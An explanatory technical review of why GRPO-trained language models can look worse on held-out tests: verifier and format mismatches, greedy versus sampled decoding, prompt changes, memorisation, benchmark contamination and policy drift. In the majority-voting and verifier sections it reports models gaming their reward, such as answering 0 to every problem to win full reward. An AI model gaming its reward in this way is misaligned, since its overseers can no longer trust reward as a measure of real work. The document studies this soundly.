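The opposite mismatch makes a capable model look bad. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) came across it in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* while comparing ways to use computing time on small models. Their default verifier read the boxed answer or, if there was no box, the last number in the text. A strict verifier accepted only boxed answers. In some runs trained on the default verifier, the model gradually stopped boxing its answers. In two runs with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, accuracy under the strict verifier fell to 0.165 and 0.077, while the default verifier still gave the same models high scores.

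A team that had trained on the default verifier and tested on the strict one would have seen a severe held-out regression, even though most answers were still correct. The default verifier gave a correct answer the same reward with or without a box, so training did not reinforce the habit of boxing answers.

Those two runs were among three whose reward gave extra credit to correct answers that were shorter than the group's other correct answers. Leaving out the box saves a few tokens, so this reward may have encouraged the change. Singh and colleagues counted an evaluation as drifted when the default verifier's score was more than 10 points above the strict one's. Drift also occurred with an ordinary correctness reward, mainly in long or fast training. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it affected 1 of 414 evaluations at the usual learning rate. At twice that rate, it affected 49 of 408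 evaluations, in 14 of the 24 runs, though only five runs still showed drift at the end.

When the team retrained the drifting set-ups with the strict verifier, none of 2,196 evaluations drifted, and accuracy under the default verifier was no lower. On the hardest problems, Qwen3-4B's average strict score was 0.631, compared with 0.520 for the runs trained on the default verifier. Nearly all of that difference came from two of the twelve seeds, the ones whose original runs had stopped boxing their answers.

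Scoring only boxed answers works best if the model already uses the box fairly often. A strict verifier would have rejected more than two thirds of the 0.5B model's right answers, leaving many groups with no reward. Verma recommends first teaching the format through the prompt and some fine-tuning on examples, then refusing to score anything outside the box. The argument for refusing is that a verifier that searches the text for a likely number can lead the model to produce text that merely looks like an answer.

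Reinforcement learning can also move answers *into* the box, and a strict test then overstates the gain. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined four public pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and the same model after RLVR on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points using answer-reading programs copied from public code. The gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points using a single program that recognised a stated answer either in a box or in the text. So 82% of the reported gain was a change of format. The figure was 77% when other language models read a sample of the responses.

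Programs that read only the box measured almost no format gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where the base models already boxed nearly all their answers. A fall in score between two checkpoints that both box their answers therefore needs a different explanation. A larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters, also showed almost no format gain, even on the multiple-choice tests. Its base model boxed its answers when the prompt asked for it, and its trained version rarely boxed them when the prompt didn't.

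Loose scoring can also distort a comparison by inflating the starting model's score. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) studies models that judge whether mathematical claims are true. When an answer had no recognisable verdict, the original scoring program took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the text. The untrained model often ran out of tokens mid-argument, so the program took verdicts from unfinished reasoning, and some of these would be right by luck. The trained models normally finished in the required format and gained almost nothing from this rule. Such a scorer understates the benefit of training and could make a small improvement look like a loss. The paper uses the strict score throughout and reports the loose score for comparison.

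Some teams deliberately use different verifiers for training and testing. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) trains on exact matches between normalised strings and reports its final results with Math-Verify, a separate verifier. This partly protects against a model that has learned the quirks of the training verifier, but it also means that the reward curve and the test score aren't on the same scale.

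### Greedy and sampled answers

Training rewards come from sampled answers, usually at a temperature of 1. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer per problem. The average score over sampled answers estimates the probability that the model answers correctly. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that a greedy score does not, and that two models with very different probabilities of answering correctly can produce identical greedy answers.

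The two scores can even move in opposite directions. Suppose each of two problems comes down to one choice between a token that leads to the right answer and one that leads to a wrong answer. Training changes the probability of the right token as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Problem B | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Sampled accuracy | 30% | 45% |
| Greedy accuracy | 50% | 0% |

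The model has become more likely to answer correctly, and the training reward would rise. But the correct token is no longer the most likely one on problem A and is not yet the most likely one on problem B, so the greedy score drops to zero.

Something like this may have happened to the 0.5B model when the last-number rule served as its reward. Its sampled accuracy rose from 0.265 to 0.325, but its greedy accuracy, as judged by Claude Haiku 4.5, fell from 0.460 before training to 0.320. The greedy test had only 50 problems, and seven fewer correct answers is a drop of about 1.5 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

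A larger test gives firmer evidence that the choice between sampled and greedy decoding matters. In one of Hou's runs with a correctness reward, sampled accuracy rose 26 points over 200 steps, from 0.214 to 0.470. Greedy accuracy started higher, at 0.423, and rose only about 10 points. Comparing the sampled score at the start with the greedy score at the end would give a gain of 31 points.

How much the choice between greedy decoding and sampling affects test scores depends on the model. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) scores the same checkpoints both ways. For Qwen2.5-Math models, the averages agree within 1.7 points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which writes much longer reasoning, they differ by 12 to 18 points because greedy decoding makes it repeat itself endlessly. The spread between training seeds also grows, from at most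 1.0 point with sampling to between 2.7 and 9.6 points with greedy decoding. A greedy test of that model could easily show an apparent regression when the only change is how often it repeats itself endlessly.

For a comparison with the training reward, the test should use the same temperature and token limit as training, and several answers per problem.

### Changes to the prompt

A model receives each problem inside a template, which may add instructions, worked examples or markers for the user's turn. If the test uses a different template from training, the task is somewhat different. The effect can be large. Hou's untrained model answered 18.3% of GSM8K questions correctly with three worked examples in the prompt, but only 0.08% with the instructions and no examples. Without the examples, 63% of its answers still had the required format, but many of them contained repeated questions or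 fragments of web code where the answer should have been.

That model was a base model with no training in following instructions, so its gap is probably near the extreme. Trained models still show smaller effects. Lyu used two prompts that differed only in whether they included a sentence asking for a boxed answer. Format accounted for 79% of the reported gain with that sentence and 86% without it. The 32-billion-parameter model that rarely boxed its answers unless asked would lose far more if a test that accepts only boxed answers left the sentence out.

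The effect of a prompt template also depends on training, because GRPO reinforces answers to prompts in the training template and does nothing directly to preserve behaviour under other templates. The simplest precaution is to use the same template for choosing problems, training and evaluation, as *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* does.

### Scoring the saved answers again

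If a team has kept the full text of its answers, it can test for a scoring mismatch without retraining anything. It runs a second verifier over the answers from the earlier and later checkpoints and compares the change in each verifier's score. Lyu devised this calculation for apparent gains, but it works equally well for falls:

$$D=\big[a_h(\text{later})-a_h(\text{earlier})\big]-\big[a_\omega(\text{later})-a_\omega(\text{earlier})\big]$$

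Here a_h is accuracy under the test's original verifier, and a_ω is accuracy under a second verifier that should recognise a clearly stated answer wherever it appears. D is the change in a_h minus the change in a_ω. Suppose a_h falls from 60% to 35% while a_ω falls from 62% to 61%. D is then −24 points, so almost all of the fall in a_h comes from how the original verifier parses the answers. Both verifiers score the same texts, so random variation in sampling the answers can't explain why they disagree.

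The training rollouts should also be scored with an independent verifier. If the reward rises while that verifier's scores stay flat or fall, the model is learning to satisfy the reward without solving more problems. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used GPT-4o's scores to detect this. If both verifiers agree that the rollouts are improving and the held-out answers are getting worse, a scoring mismatch is an unlikely cause.

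The second verifier can be wrong too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that even complete training logs cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that the verifier accepts, because the same logs are consistent with different sets of accepted answers being right. A second verifier adds outside information, but if it accepts the same wrong answers as the first, their agreement is not evidence that an answer is right. Someone therefore has to read a sample of answers, including some on which the verifiers agree. In the 0.5B experiment, a person labelled 50 answers before relying on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The person and the model agreed on 48, and the two disagreements turned out to be the person's mistakes.

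Testing sampled instead of greedy decoding, a new prompt or a higher token limit also requires fresh answers from the saved checkpoints, because the saved answers only show what the model wrote under the original conditions. Verma describes an evaluation that cut off the model's reasoning at 512 tokens and then searched the fragment for an answer. A second verifier could not have recovered answers the model never reached. The repaired test switched off the long reasoning, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and read only the boxed answer. The trained model then scored 90.5 and the base model 89.5, a difference that Verma attributes to noise on a task that was too easy for both.

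Rescoring also cannot show whether a change of format matters. A person reading the unboxed answers from Singh and colleagues' runs would lose little, but software that reads only the box would get almost nothing from them. If every reasonable verifier finds fewer correct answers at the later checkpoint, under the same prompt and sampling settings, the fall is real, but rescoring does not explain it. The model may have overfitted to its training problems, or its behaviour may have changed in some more general way.

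## When does the model memorise its training problems?

A model overfits when it improves on its training problems but not on fresh problems from the same source. The simplest cause is memorisation, in which the model learns which answer goes with which problem. GRPO seems badly suited to memorisation, because training never shows the model a correct solution. The verifier returns only a 1 or a 0 for each rollout, which is at most one bit of information.

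### How single bits add up to an answer

It takes about ten bits to specify a whole number between 0 and 999, so eight such answers take about 80. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight rollouts for each of 64 prompts at each of 496 steps, so every run produced 253,952 rewards. Each problem received 31,744 rewards when the training set had eight problems, and about 124 when it had 2,048. The rewards carry less information than these counts suggest, because a reward that was nearly certain in advance carries almost none, but they can still carry more than enough to specify an answer.

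Training can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced it. If each rollout has a 2% chance of ending on the right number and the problem gets 64 rollouts per step, at least one rollout will be right in 73% of steps. GRPO reinforces a correct rollout equally whether its reasoning is sound or contains a mistake and still ends on the right number.

The model could learn either of two things from such a rollout: a method that works on other problems, or a link between this problem's wording and its answer. The link earns a reward only if the same problem comes up again, so memorisation is most likely when training makes many passes through a small set of problems.

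*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run of this kind, which used DAPO to train a model on tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether code meets its specification. The run made about 13 passes through the training problems. Validation reward peaked at 0.581 at step 430, and the training and validation curves later diverged. Both curves average the same verifier-based reward, so mismatched scoring is an unlikely cause. Memorisation could explain the divergence, but the model's general behaviour also changes over 13 passes, and the timing alone can't show which was responsible. Held-out accuracy can also slip without repeated passes, as one of Jayadas and colleagues' runs showed.

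### Training on eight problems

Rahman and colleagues varied the number of training problems from 8 to 2,048. They ran GRPO on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, using mathematics problems, science problems and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. In the eight-problem runs, they repeated each problem eight times to fill the batch.

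They describe each run by its saturation step, the first step at which the average training reward comes within 1% of the highest value it reaches in the run:

$$t_{\text{sat}}=\min\{t\le T-50:\ \bar r_t\ge 0.99\,\bar r_{\max}\}$$

Here r̄_t is the average training reward at step t, r̄_max is its maximum over the run, and T = 496 is the total number of steps. The search stops 50 steps before the end so that a late peak doesn't count as saturation. The threshold is relative to the run's maximum, so a run can saturate without solving all its problems.

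The table gives the results for eight mathematics problems. Gains are in percentage points, measured from the start of training to the saturation step and averaged over 16 answers per test problem. AMC is another mathematics benchmark, and SCP-Hard is a set of science questions.

| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 gain | AMC gain | SCP-Hard gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
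| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 or 42.6 | 12.7 or 15.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 or 2.0 |

Where a cell has two figures, the main text and the appendix disagree.

The Llama model reached its maximum reward more than five times as fast as the mathematical Qwen model and gained about a third as much on MATH-500. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a long rise in reward before saturation accompanies learning that generalises, and that rapid saturation is a sign of memorisation. The difference between the Llama and Qwen families fits this conclusion, but the results within the Qwen family fit it only partly. The general Qwen model saturated much earlier than the mathematical one and gained less on AMC and SCP-Hard, but it gained more on MATH-500, whichever figure is right.

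When a model's eight-problem run saturated, the same model trained for as many steps on 2,048 mathematics problems was usually no better. Even Llama, at step 55, averaged 0.9 points lower across the mathematics benchmarks with 2,048 problems than with eight. More data helped later, when the eight-problem run had little left to learn from. Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalise substantially, while the Qwen models did almost equally well on mathematics with any number. On the graph puzzles, which are probably rare in pretraining data, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also saturated early, at step 150, and did better with more data.

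Whether any of these runs regressed is unclear. Rahman and colleagues report a "post-saturation residual", which they define as the best later score minus the score at saturation:

$$\Delta_{\text{post}}=\max_{t_{\text{sat}}\le t\le T}M(t)-M(t_{\text{sat}})$$

M(t) is the benchmark score at step t. The range includes the saturation step, so the residual can't be less than zero, but the paper reports −1.9 for Llama on MATH-500 and −2.1 on AMC. If the calculation left out the saturation step, these values mean that every later checkpoint scored lower than the one at saturation, and the run may have regressed slightly. Because the calculation is unclear, it is safer to say only that Llama gained little and stopped gaining early.

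### Wrong labels and self-generated rewards

Mislabelled problems test memorisation more directly, because solving them correctly earns no reward. Rahman and colleagues mislabelled a fraction of 2,048 training problems by replacing each correct answer with the most common wrong answer among 96 sampled from the model.

With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did about as well on the tests as with clean labels. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains even with 70% wrong. Llama's test scores got worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen's on graph puzzles. But Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same at every noise level. It learned to produce the wrong labels about as easily as the right ones, which is good evidence that its reward didn't depend on solving the problems. It may not have memorised each label separately, though. The wrong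 labels were its own most frequent mistakes, so it could also have earned rewards by making the same kinds of mistake more consistently.

The team also tried rewards that need no labels, using 1,024 training problems. In majority voting, the model answers each problem 16 times, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one. The self-certainty reward is higher when the next-token probabilities are further from uniform. Majority voting helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics and science but failed on the other models, and self-certainty made performance collapse everywhere.

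Under majority voting, a model can receive full reward for a wrong answer. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was asked how much sucrose was needed to make a solution. It correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. It also gave 0 as the maximum speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. If every rollout gives 0, every rollout matches the majority answer and receives full reward. Llama's test accuracy on mathematics also fell under both self-generated rewards while its training reward rose. This pattern of held-out regression comes from a reward that measures the wrong thing, as in the format-only runs, rather than from memorised answers.

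### Correct answers that the reasoning doesn't support

Rahman and colleagues examined the text of the rollouts to look for the difference between the model families. They call a response faithful if its reasoning is consistent with its final answer and sufficient to justify it, even if the answer is wrong. At selected checkpoints, they used OpenAI's o3 model to label 16 responses to each of eight training problems as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned.

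On mathematics, a much smaller share of Llama's correct answers had reasoning that supported them. A second judge model rated Llama's solutions to the training problems as more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain Llama's early saturation. In many of these varied solutions, the reasoning didn't lead to the stated answer.

This evidence is weaker outside mathematics. On science, nearly all the models' correct answers had supporting reasoning, and on graph puzzles the share was similar for Qwen and Llama. Rahman and colleagues could separate the models there only by measuring the variety among faithful responses. The check on the judge, o3, was also limited. Two other judge models agreed substantially with it (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 and 0.65), but they were compared on only 16 responses, all from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That doesn't establish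 how well o3 judges Llama's less orderly reasoning.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that a model's training before GRPO matters. The team fine-tuned copies of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics prompts. Some copies were trained on long reasoning traces that ended in correct answers, and others on only the final written solutions to the same prompts. In half of the set-ups, the model had already been trained on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning. Each copy then went through GRPO with eight problems, with 70% wrong labels, or with majority voting.

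Fine-tuning on reasoning traces delayed saturation, raised the share of faithful responses and improved test scores in the eight-problem and majority-vote runs. Fine-tuning on solutions alone did not have these effects, even after training on the extra mathematical text. Combining the extra text with reasoning traces gave the best results in all three settings. When 70% of the labels were wrong, reasoning traces without the extra text brought no meaningful improvement.

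Since every copy was a Llama model, inherent differences between Llama and Qwen can't account for these results. But besides changing faithfulness, the traces taught the model to write long answers and contained about four times as many tokens as the solutions, so the experiment doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause. The team also ran the standard instruction-tuned Llama through the same three settings, and its test scores stayed flat or declined. This seems inconsistent with its 10.8-point gain on MATH-500 in the earlier experiment, although the token limit had since increased from 2,048 to 8,192.

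### One problem for two thousand steps

Rahman and colleagues advise that more reinforcement learning is unlikely to help once the training reward has levelled off and test scores are flat. Wang, Yang and colleagues had already found in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) that a levelled-off reward alone is not a reason to stop.

"Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example" (Wang et al., 2025) reports training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single problem, which asks for the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. The training label was 12.8, though the exact answer is closer to 12.7. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and eight rollouts per copy, for a total of 1,024 attempts. Training accuracy saturated before step 100, but the average score on six mathematics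 benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When the model was trained on a geometry question instead, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

Nonsense appeared in the model's answers to the sail problem only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts at the problem. By step 1,860, the answers were long stretches of multilingual nonsense mixed with the correct calculation. The model had clearly overfitted this problem, but its answers to the held-out MATH-500 problems were still readable, and 74% were correct, up from 36% before training.

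If every rollout is correct, all the advantages are zero. Training still changed Wang and colleagues' model because their objective included an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its next-token probabilities spread out. The bonus caused occasional mistakes. When one rollout in a group of eight is wrong, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven correct ones get +0.38, so learning resumes. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after step 150. Rahman and colleagues used no such bonus, which may be one reason their models gained so little after saturation.

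The model can't have learned much mathematics from the sail problem, because before training it could already do every step reliably except the final cube root. Much of the improvement came from finishing answers properly. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the verifier could read, right or wrong, MATH-500 accuracy rose by 29.4 points to 65.4%. The reward for correct answers raised it by 36.8 points to 72.8% at the checkpoint with the best six-benchmark average.

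A second language model graded the responses without regard to boxes, and its accuracy figures stayed within a few points of the original scorer's throughout, so the improvement didn't come just from moving correct answers into a box. The untrained model often repeated itself at the end of a response, in up to 40% of cases on MATH-500, which can prevent it from reaching an answer.

The 29.4 points are also close to the 29.7 points that the same Qwen model gained from Rahman and colleagues' eight problems. The match may be a coincidence, because Rahman and colleagues' tests used sampled answers and Wang's used greedy decoding for MATH-500. Still, much of the apparent generalisation from very few problems could be the model learning to finish its answers. An instruction-tuned Llama has less of this to learn, so its gains would look small by comparison.

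Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong label does more harm when the model sometimes gives that answer. Changing the sail problem's label to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, cut the best MATH-500 score from 74.8% to 57.0%. Changing it to a huge number that the model would never guess cut the score only to 64.4%, because no rollout earned the reward and there was nothing to reinforce. Random wrong labels on 60% of a set of 1,209 problems lowered the six-benchmark average only from 35.9% to 34.6%.

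Other models benefited less from a single problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by only 1.5 points on average, and its test scores began to decline before step 200 in almost every set-up, including those with more problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 declined after about 100 steps with one problem, but improved for longer with four or sixteen. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's test performance also started to drop with the larger set of 1,209 problems, while its training accuracy was still rising. That run had made more than 100 passes through its data by step 1,000.

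These results show that training on fewer problems does not always produce a worse model, but the scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report, and picked the sail problem from the 1,209 because its training accuracy had varied most during an earlier run.

### A higher reward without a better test score

If some of the training reward comes from memorised problems, it should be possible to lower that reward without lowering test accuracy. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* by discarding most of the changes GRPO had made to the model.

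A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. The change that training makes to a matrix can be split into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern is built from two lists of numbers, u_i and v_i, and σ_i gives its size. The largest pattern is the rank-1 component. Every ten steps, Ye and colleagues calculated the total change in the weights since the start of training and kept only its rank-1 component. Because this component is a small part of the total change, they scaled it up to the same overall size before adding it to the original weights. They then trained for another ten steps from these new weights.

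Ye and colleagues compared this method with ordinary GRPO by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Ordinary GRPO earned clearly higher training rewards, but test accuracy differed only marginally between the two methods. They call this "implicit reward overfitting".

The comparison shows a gap between two runs, but it doesn't show a held-out regression because it doesn't track whether the ordinary run's test accuracy fell over time. At most, it shows that the ordinary run's extra training reward was of little use on the test. That extra reward may not have come from memorising problems. Replacing the other run's weights every ten steps may also have disturbed its policy and lowered its reward until the next few updates repaired it. Scoring both models on the same training problems and on fresh ones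 would help separate these possibilities.

The discarded changes weren't just noise or memorised answers. The Qwen and Llama models trained with the substitution did markedly worse on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues took models that others had already trained and reduced the whole training change to its rank-1 component once. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, the scores were:

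| Ability | Full update | Rank-1 only |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 53.4 | 46.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5 | 83.4 |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| Safety (SafetyBench) | 86.6 | 82.2 |

Most of the other models trained only with reinforcement learning got worse in the same way. Ye and colleagues infer that the smaller patterns preserve abilities outside mathematics, but scaling up a single pattern could also have caused the decline. They don't recommend the substitution as a way to improve training.

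### Benchmarks the model has already seen

A benchmark held out from GRPO can still fail to reveal overfitting if its problems were in the large collection of text the model learned from earlier, during pretraining. Researchers call such a benchmark contaminated.

An invented example shows how this hides a regression. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 500 problems appeared in the pretraining data. GRPO makes the model more likely to recall their answers, but makes it worse at problems it has never seen:

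| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 200 seen problems | 40% | 80% |
| 300 unseen problems | 40% | 30% |
| All 500 | 40% | 50% |

The benchmark shows a ten-point gain, although accuracy on new problems has fallen by ten points.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially on MATH-500 and AIME even when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers. A random reward, such as a 1 or a 0 given to each rollout by coin toss, contains no information about mathematics, so any gain must come from something the model already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination of the pretraining data, from which Qwen2.5 had probably memorised the test problems. One way to check for memorisation is to show a model only the first part of a benchmark question and see whether it can complete the rest and give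 the answer.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this check in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B both showed signs of having memorised benchmark questions, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not. Training with misleading rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy only marginally on LiveMathBench, a comparison benchmark they treat as free of leaked problems. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that training changed how it laid out its answers.

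Another measure is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. If it gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. As Qwen2.5-Math trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell while the perplexity of the full text, question included, rose. The model was getting worse at predicting mathematical text in general but better at predicting these answers. On LiveMathBench the answers stayed hard to predict, and for Llama both perplexities rose.

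Yan and colleagues traced the recall to a few middle layers of the network, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular neurons there. For these tests, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition is loose, because it would also count questions the model got right only because it had learned to finish its answers. The perplexity results and the check with partial questions are better evidence of memorisation.

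*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a different account of random rewards. On average, a random reward makes no answer more or less likely, because every rollout has the same chance of a positive or a negative advantage. GRPO's clipping upsets this balance, and the paper finds that the resulting updates mainly change the policy's entropy. It also argues that contamination wasn't involved, because the paper's training datasets aren't among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This is a weak objection, since the list may be incomplete and the main concern is contamination with the *test* problems. The two accounts are compatible, because clipping can explain why a random reward changes the model at all, and contamination can explain why the change helps much more on MATH-500 than on LiveMathBench.

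Much of the evidence on memorisation in GRPO, including Wang's and most of Rahman's, comes from Qwen models tested on MATH-500, so some of the apparent generalisation may be recall of problems seen in pretraining. Contamination can't explain all of it, because in Rahman's experiments Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on eight graph puzzles and improved by 8.3 and 19.8 points on two kinds of newly generated puzzle, which it could not have seen in pretraining. The same training raised its MATH-500 score by 21.0 points, and recall and better-finished answers are both plausible reasons for that gain.

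Contamination tests may miss memorised problems if they are run after GRPO. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), contaminated models' detection scores mostly fell after reinforcement learning, even when that training included the memorised problems. A clean result for the trained model is therefore weak evidence that it is uncontaminated, and it is better to test the starting model.

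## What is policy drift, and how can it lower held-out accuracy?

Policy drift is a change in a model's behaviour that the training reward neither encourages nor penalises. It can lower held-out accuracy even if the model memorises nothing. GRPO scores only the answers to the training problems, but each update changes weights that the model uses for everything it writes. For example, the training problems in *DAPO* all have whole-number answers, because the team rewrote them to make checking easier. A model trained on them might learn to round its final answers. Rounding wouldn't lower the training reward, which could keep rising, but the model would get held-out problems with fractional answers wrong.

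Researchers measure how far the model's probabilities have moved, because no formula separates drift from the changes that make the model better at its task. They use the word "drift" for two distances. The first is between the current policy and the reference model, and it builds up over the whole run. The second is between the model that sampled the latest answers and the model that is learning from them. This second distance can shrink to almost nothing each time the sampling software receives new weights, but until then it can send the training updates in the wrong direction.

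### Measuring the two distances

The distance from the reference model is usually a KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}\Big]$$

Here o is an answer to problem q, and π_ref is the reference model. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible answer, so software estimates the divergence from answers the policy has just written. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimates. If r_t is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, they are

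$$K1_t=-\log r_t,\qquad K3_t=r_t-1-\log r_t$$

Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between "so" and "but", and the policy now favours "so" by 90:10. K1 is 0.59 when the policy writes "so" and −1.61 when it writes "but". K3 is 0.14 for "so" and 2.39 for "but". Both average 0.37 when weighted 90:10, which matches the true divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample, though not in this example, so GRPO software generally uses it.

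This is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over text that the policy generates. The *forward* version uses text from the reference model instead.

For the gap between sampling and updating, the basic quantity is the change in each sampled token's log-probability:

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{samp}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$$

π_samp is the probability that the sampling software used. If it drew a token at probability 0.20 and the model in training now gives that token 0.24, δ is log 1.2, or 0.18. The average of −δ over the sampled tokens estimates the KL divergence between the two models. Positive and negative values cancel in that average, so Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *Or Else*, average the absolute values instead.

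### Why clipping doesn't keep the policy near its start

GRPO's clip compares the policy with the model that generated the current batch, so the point of comparison moves with each new batch. If a token's probability starts at 0.01 and rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten updates, with fresh rollouts each time, it reaches 0.062, about 6.2 times where it started, without passing the clip's limit. A probability multiplied by 0.8 each time would end at about a tenth of its original value. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so the clip put almost no limit on how far the policy could move over the whole run.

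Clipping doesn't strictly limit the size of a single update. It has no effect on the first update from a batch. In later updates, it can remove a token's own gradient, but gradients from other tokens change the same weights and can still push that token's probability further. Rane and colleagues conclude that clipping sets no hard bound on the size of a step, on the KL divergence or on the drift that accumulates over a run.

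One smoother replacement for the clip has a gradient that fades to zero as a token approaches a set margin. In runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and groups of only two answers, it didn't consistently reduce how far the trained model moved from the model that had sampled the batch. The clip's abrupt edge is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of drift, at least in a setup that small.

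### The dispute over the KL penalty

GRPO's optional KL penalty does act on the policy's total distance from the reference model. The argument for the penalty is that every departure from that model lowers the objective, so training should keep only changes that raise reward enough to compensate, and a habit of rounding that didn't raise reward would disappear.

*DAPO* dropped the KL penalty, arguing that it comes from training on human preferences, where the aim is to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far. On this argument, a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and the penalty discourages the necessary changes along with the useless ones. This is plausible, but *DAPO* reports no run that tests removing the penalty separately from the other changes to GRPO.

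Other teams have run that test. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes staged training of a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with β at 0.001. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back until its KL divergence was close to zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 hardly improved any further. The Skywork team then set β to zero for all its released models.

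In other experiments, the KL penalty made little difference. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports an average score on five benchmarks of 53.37 for Qwen3-1.7B with the penalty and 53.97 without it. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), removing it barely changed the final scores and slightly slowed convergence, and the team kept it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists successful projects that trained without the penalty (Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO and MiMo) and others that kept it (Light-R1 and Logic-RL). The ScaleRL run that held its gains for 100,000 GPU-hours also started from a recipe with no KL term.

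A strong penalty hinders learning. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares β values of 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.001, the model was about as capable as with ordinary GRPO, and its text was no easier for the reference model to predict, so the penalty had little effect. At 0.1, the text stayed much closer to what the reference model would write, but accuracy was more than five points lower. Shah and colleagues also found that scores fell as β rose from 0.05 to 1.

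The same β of 0.001 was too strong in the Skywork run and too weak to matter in the *Tandem* run, so the coefficient alone is a poor guide to how tightly the KL penalty constrains the policy. The constraint depends on the penalty's size relative to the reward gradient, and that gradient shrinks as more groups contain only correct or only incorrect answers.

The best evidence for the KL penalty comes from runs in which GRPO made the model worse. *Where to Look* (2026) applied GRPO to a model that has to move through a scene to reach a target viewpoint. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time before GRPO, 15.0% after GRPO with β at 0.05, and 9.4% after GRPO with β at 0.01. The stronger penalty reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. If the training reward didn't fall, both runs were held-out regressions.

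Shah and colleagues found that the penalty also helped when the sampling software used old weights. They trained Qwen3-4B on the number game Countdown with rollouts up to 20 updates old. Training became unstable without the penalty but remained stable with a β of 0.005 when they applied the penalty in either of two suitable ways.

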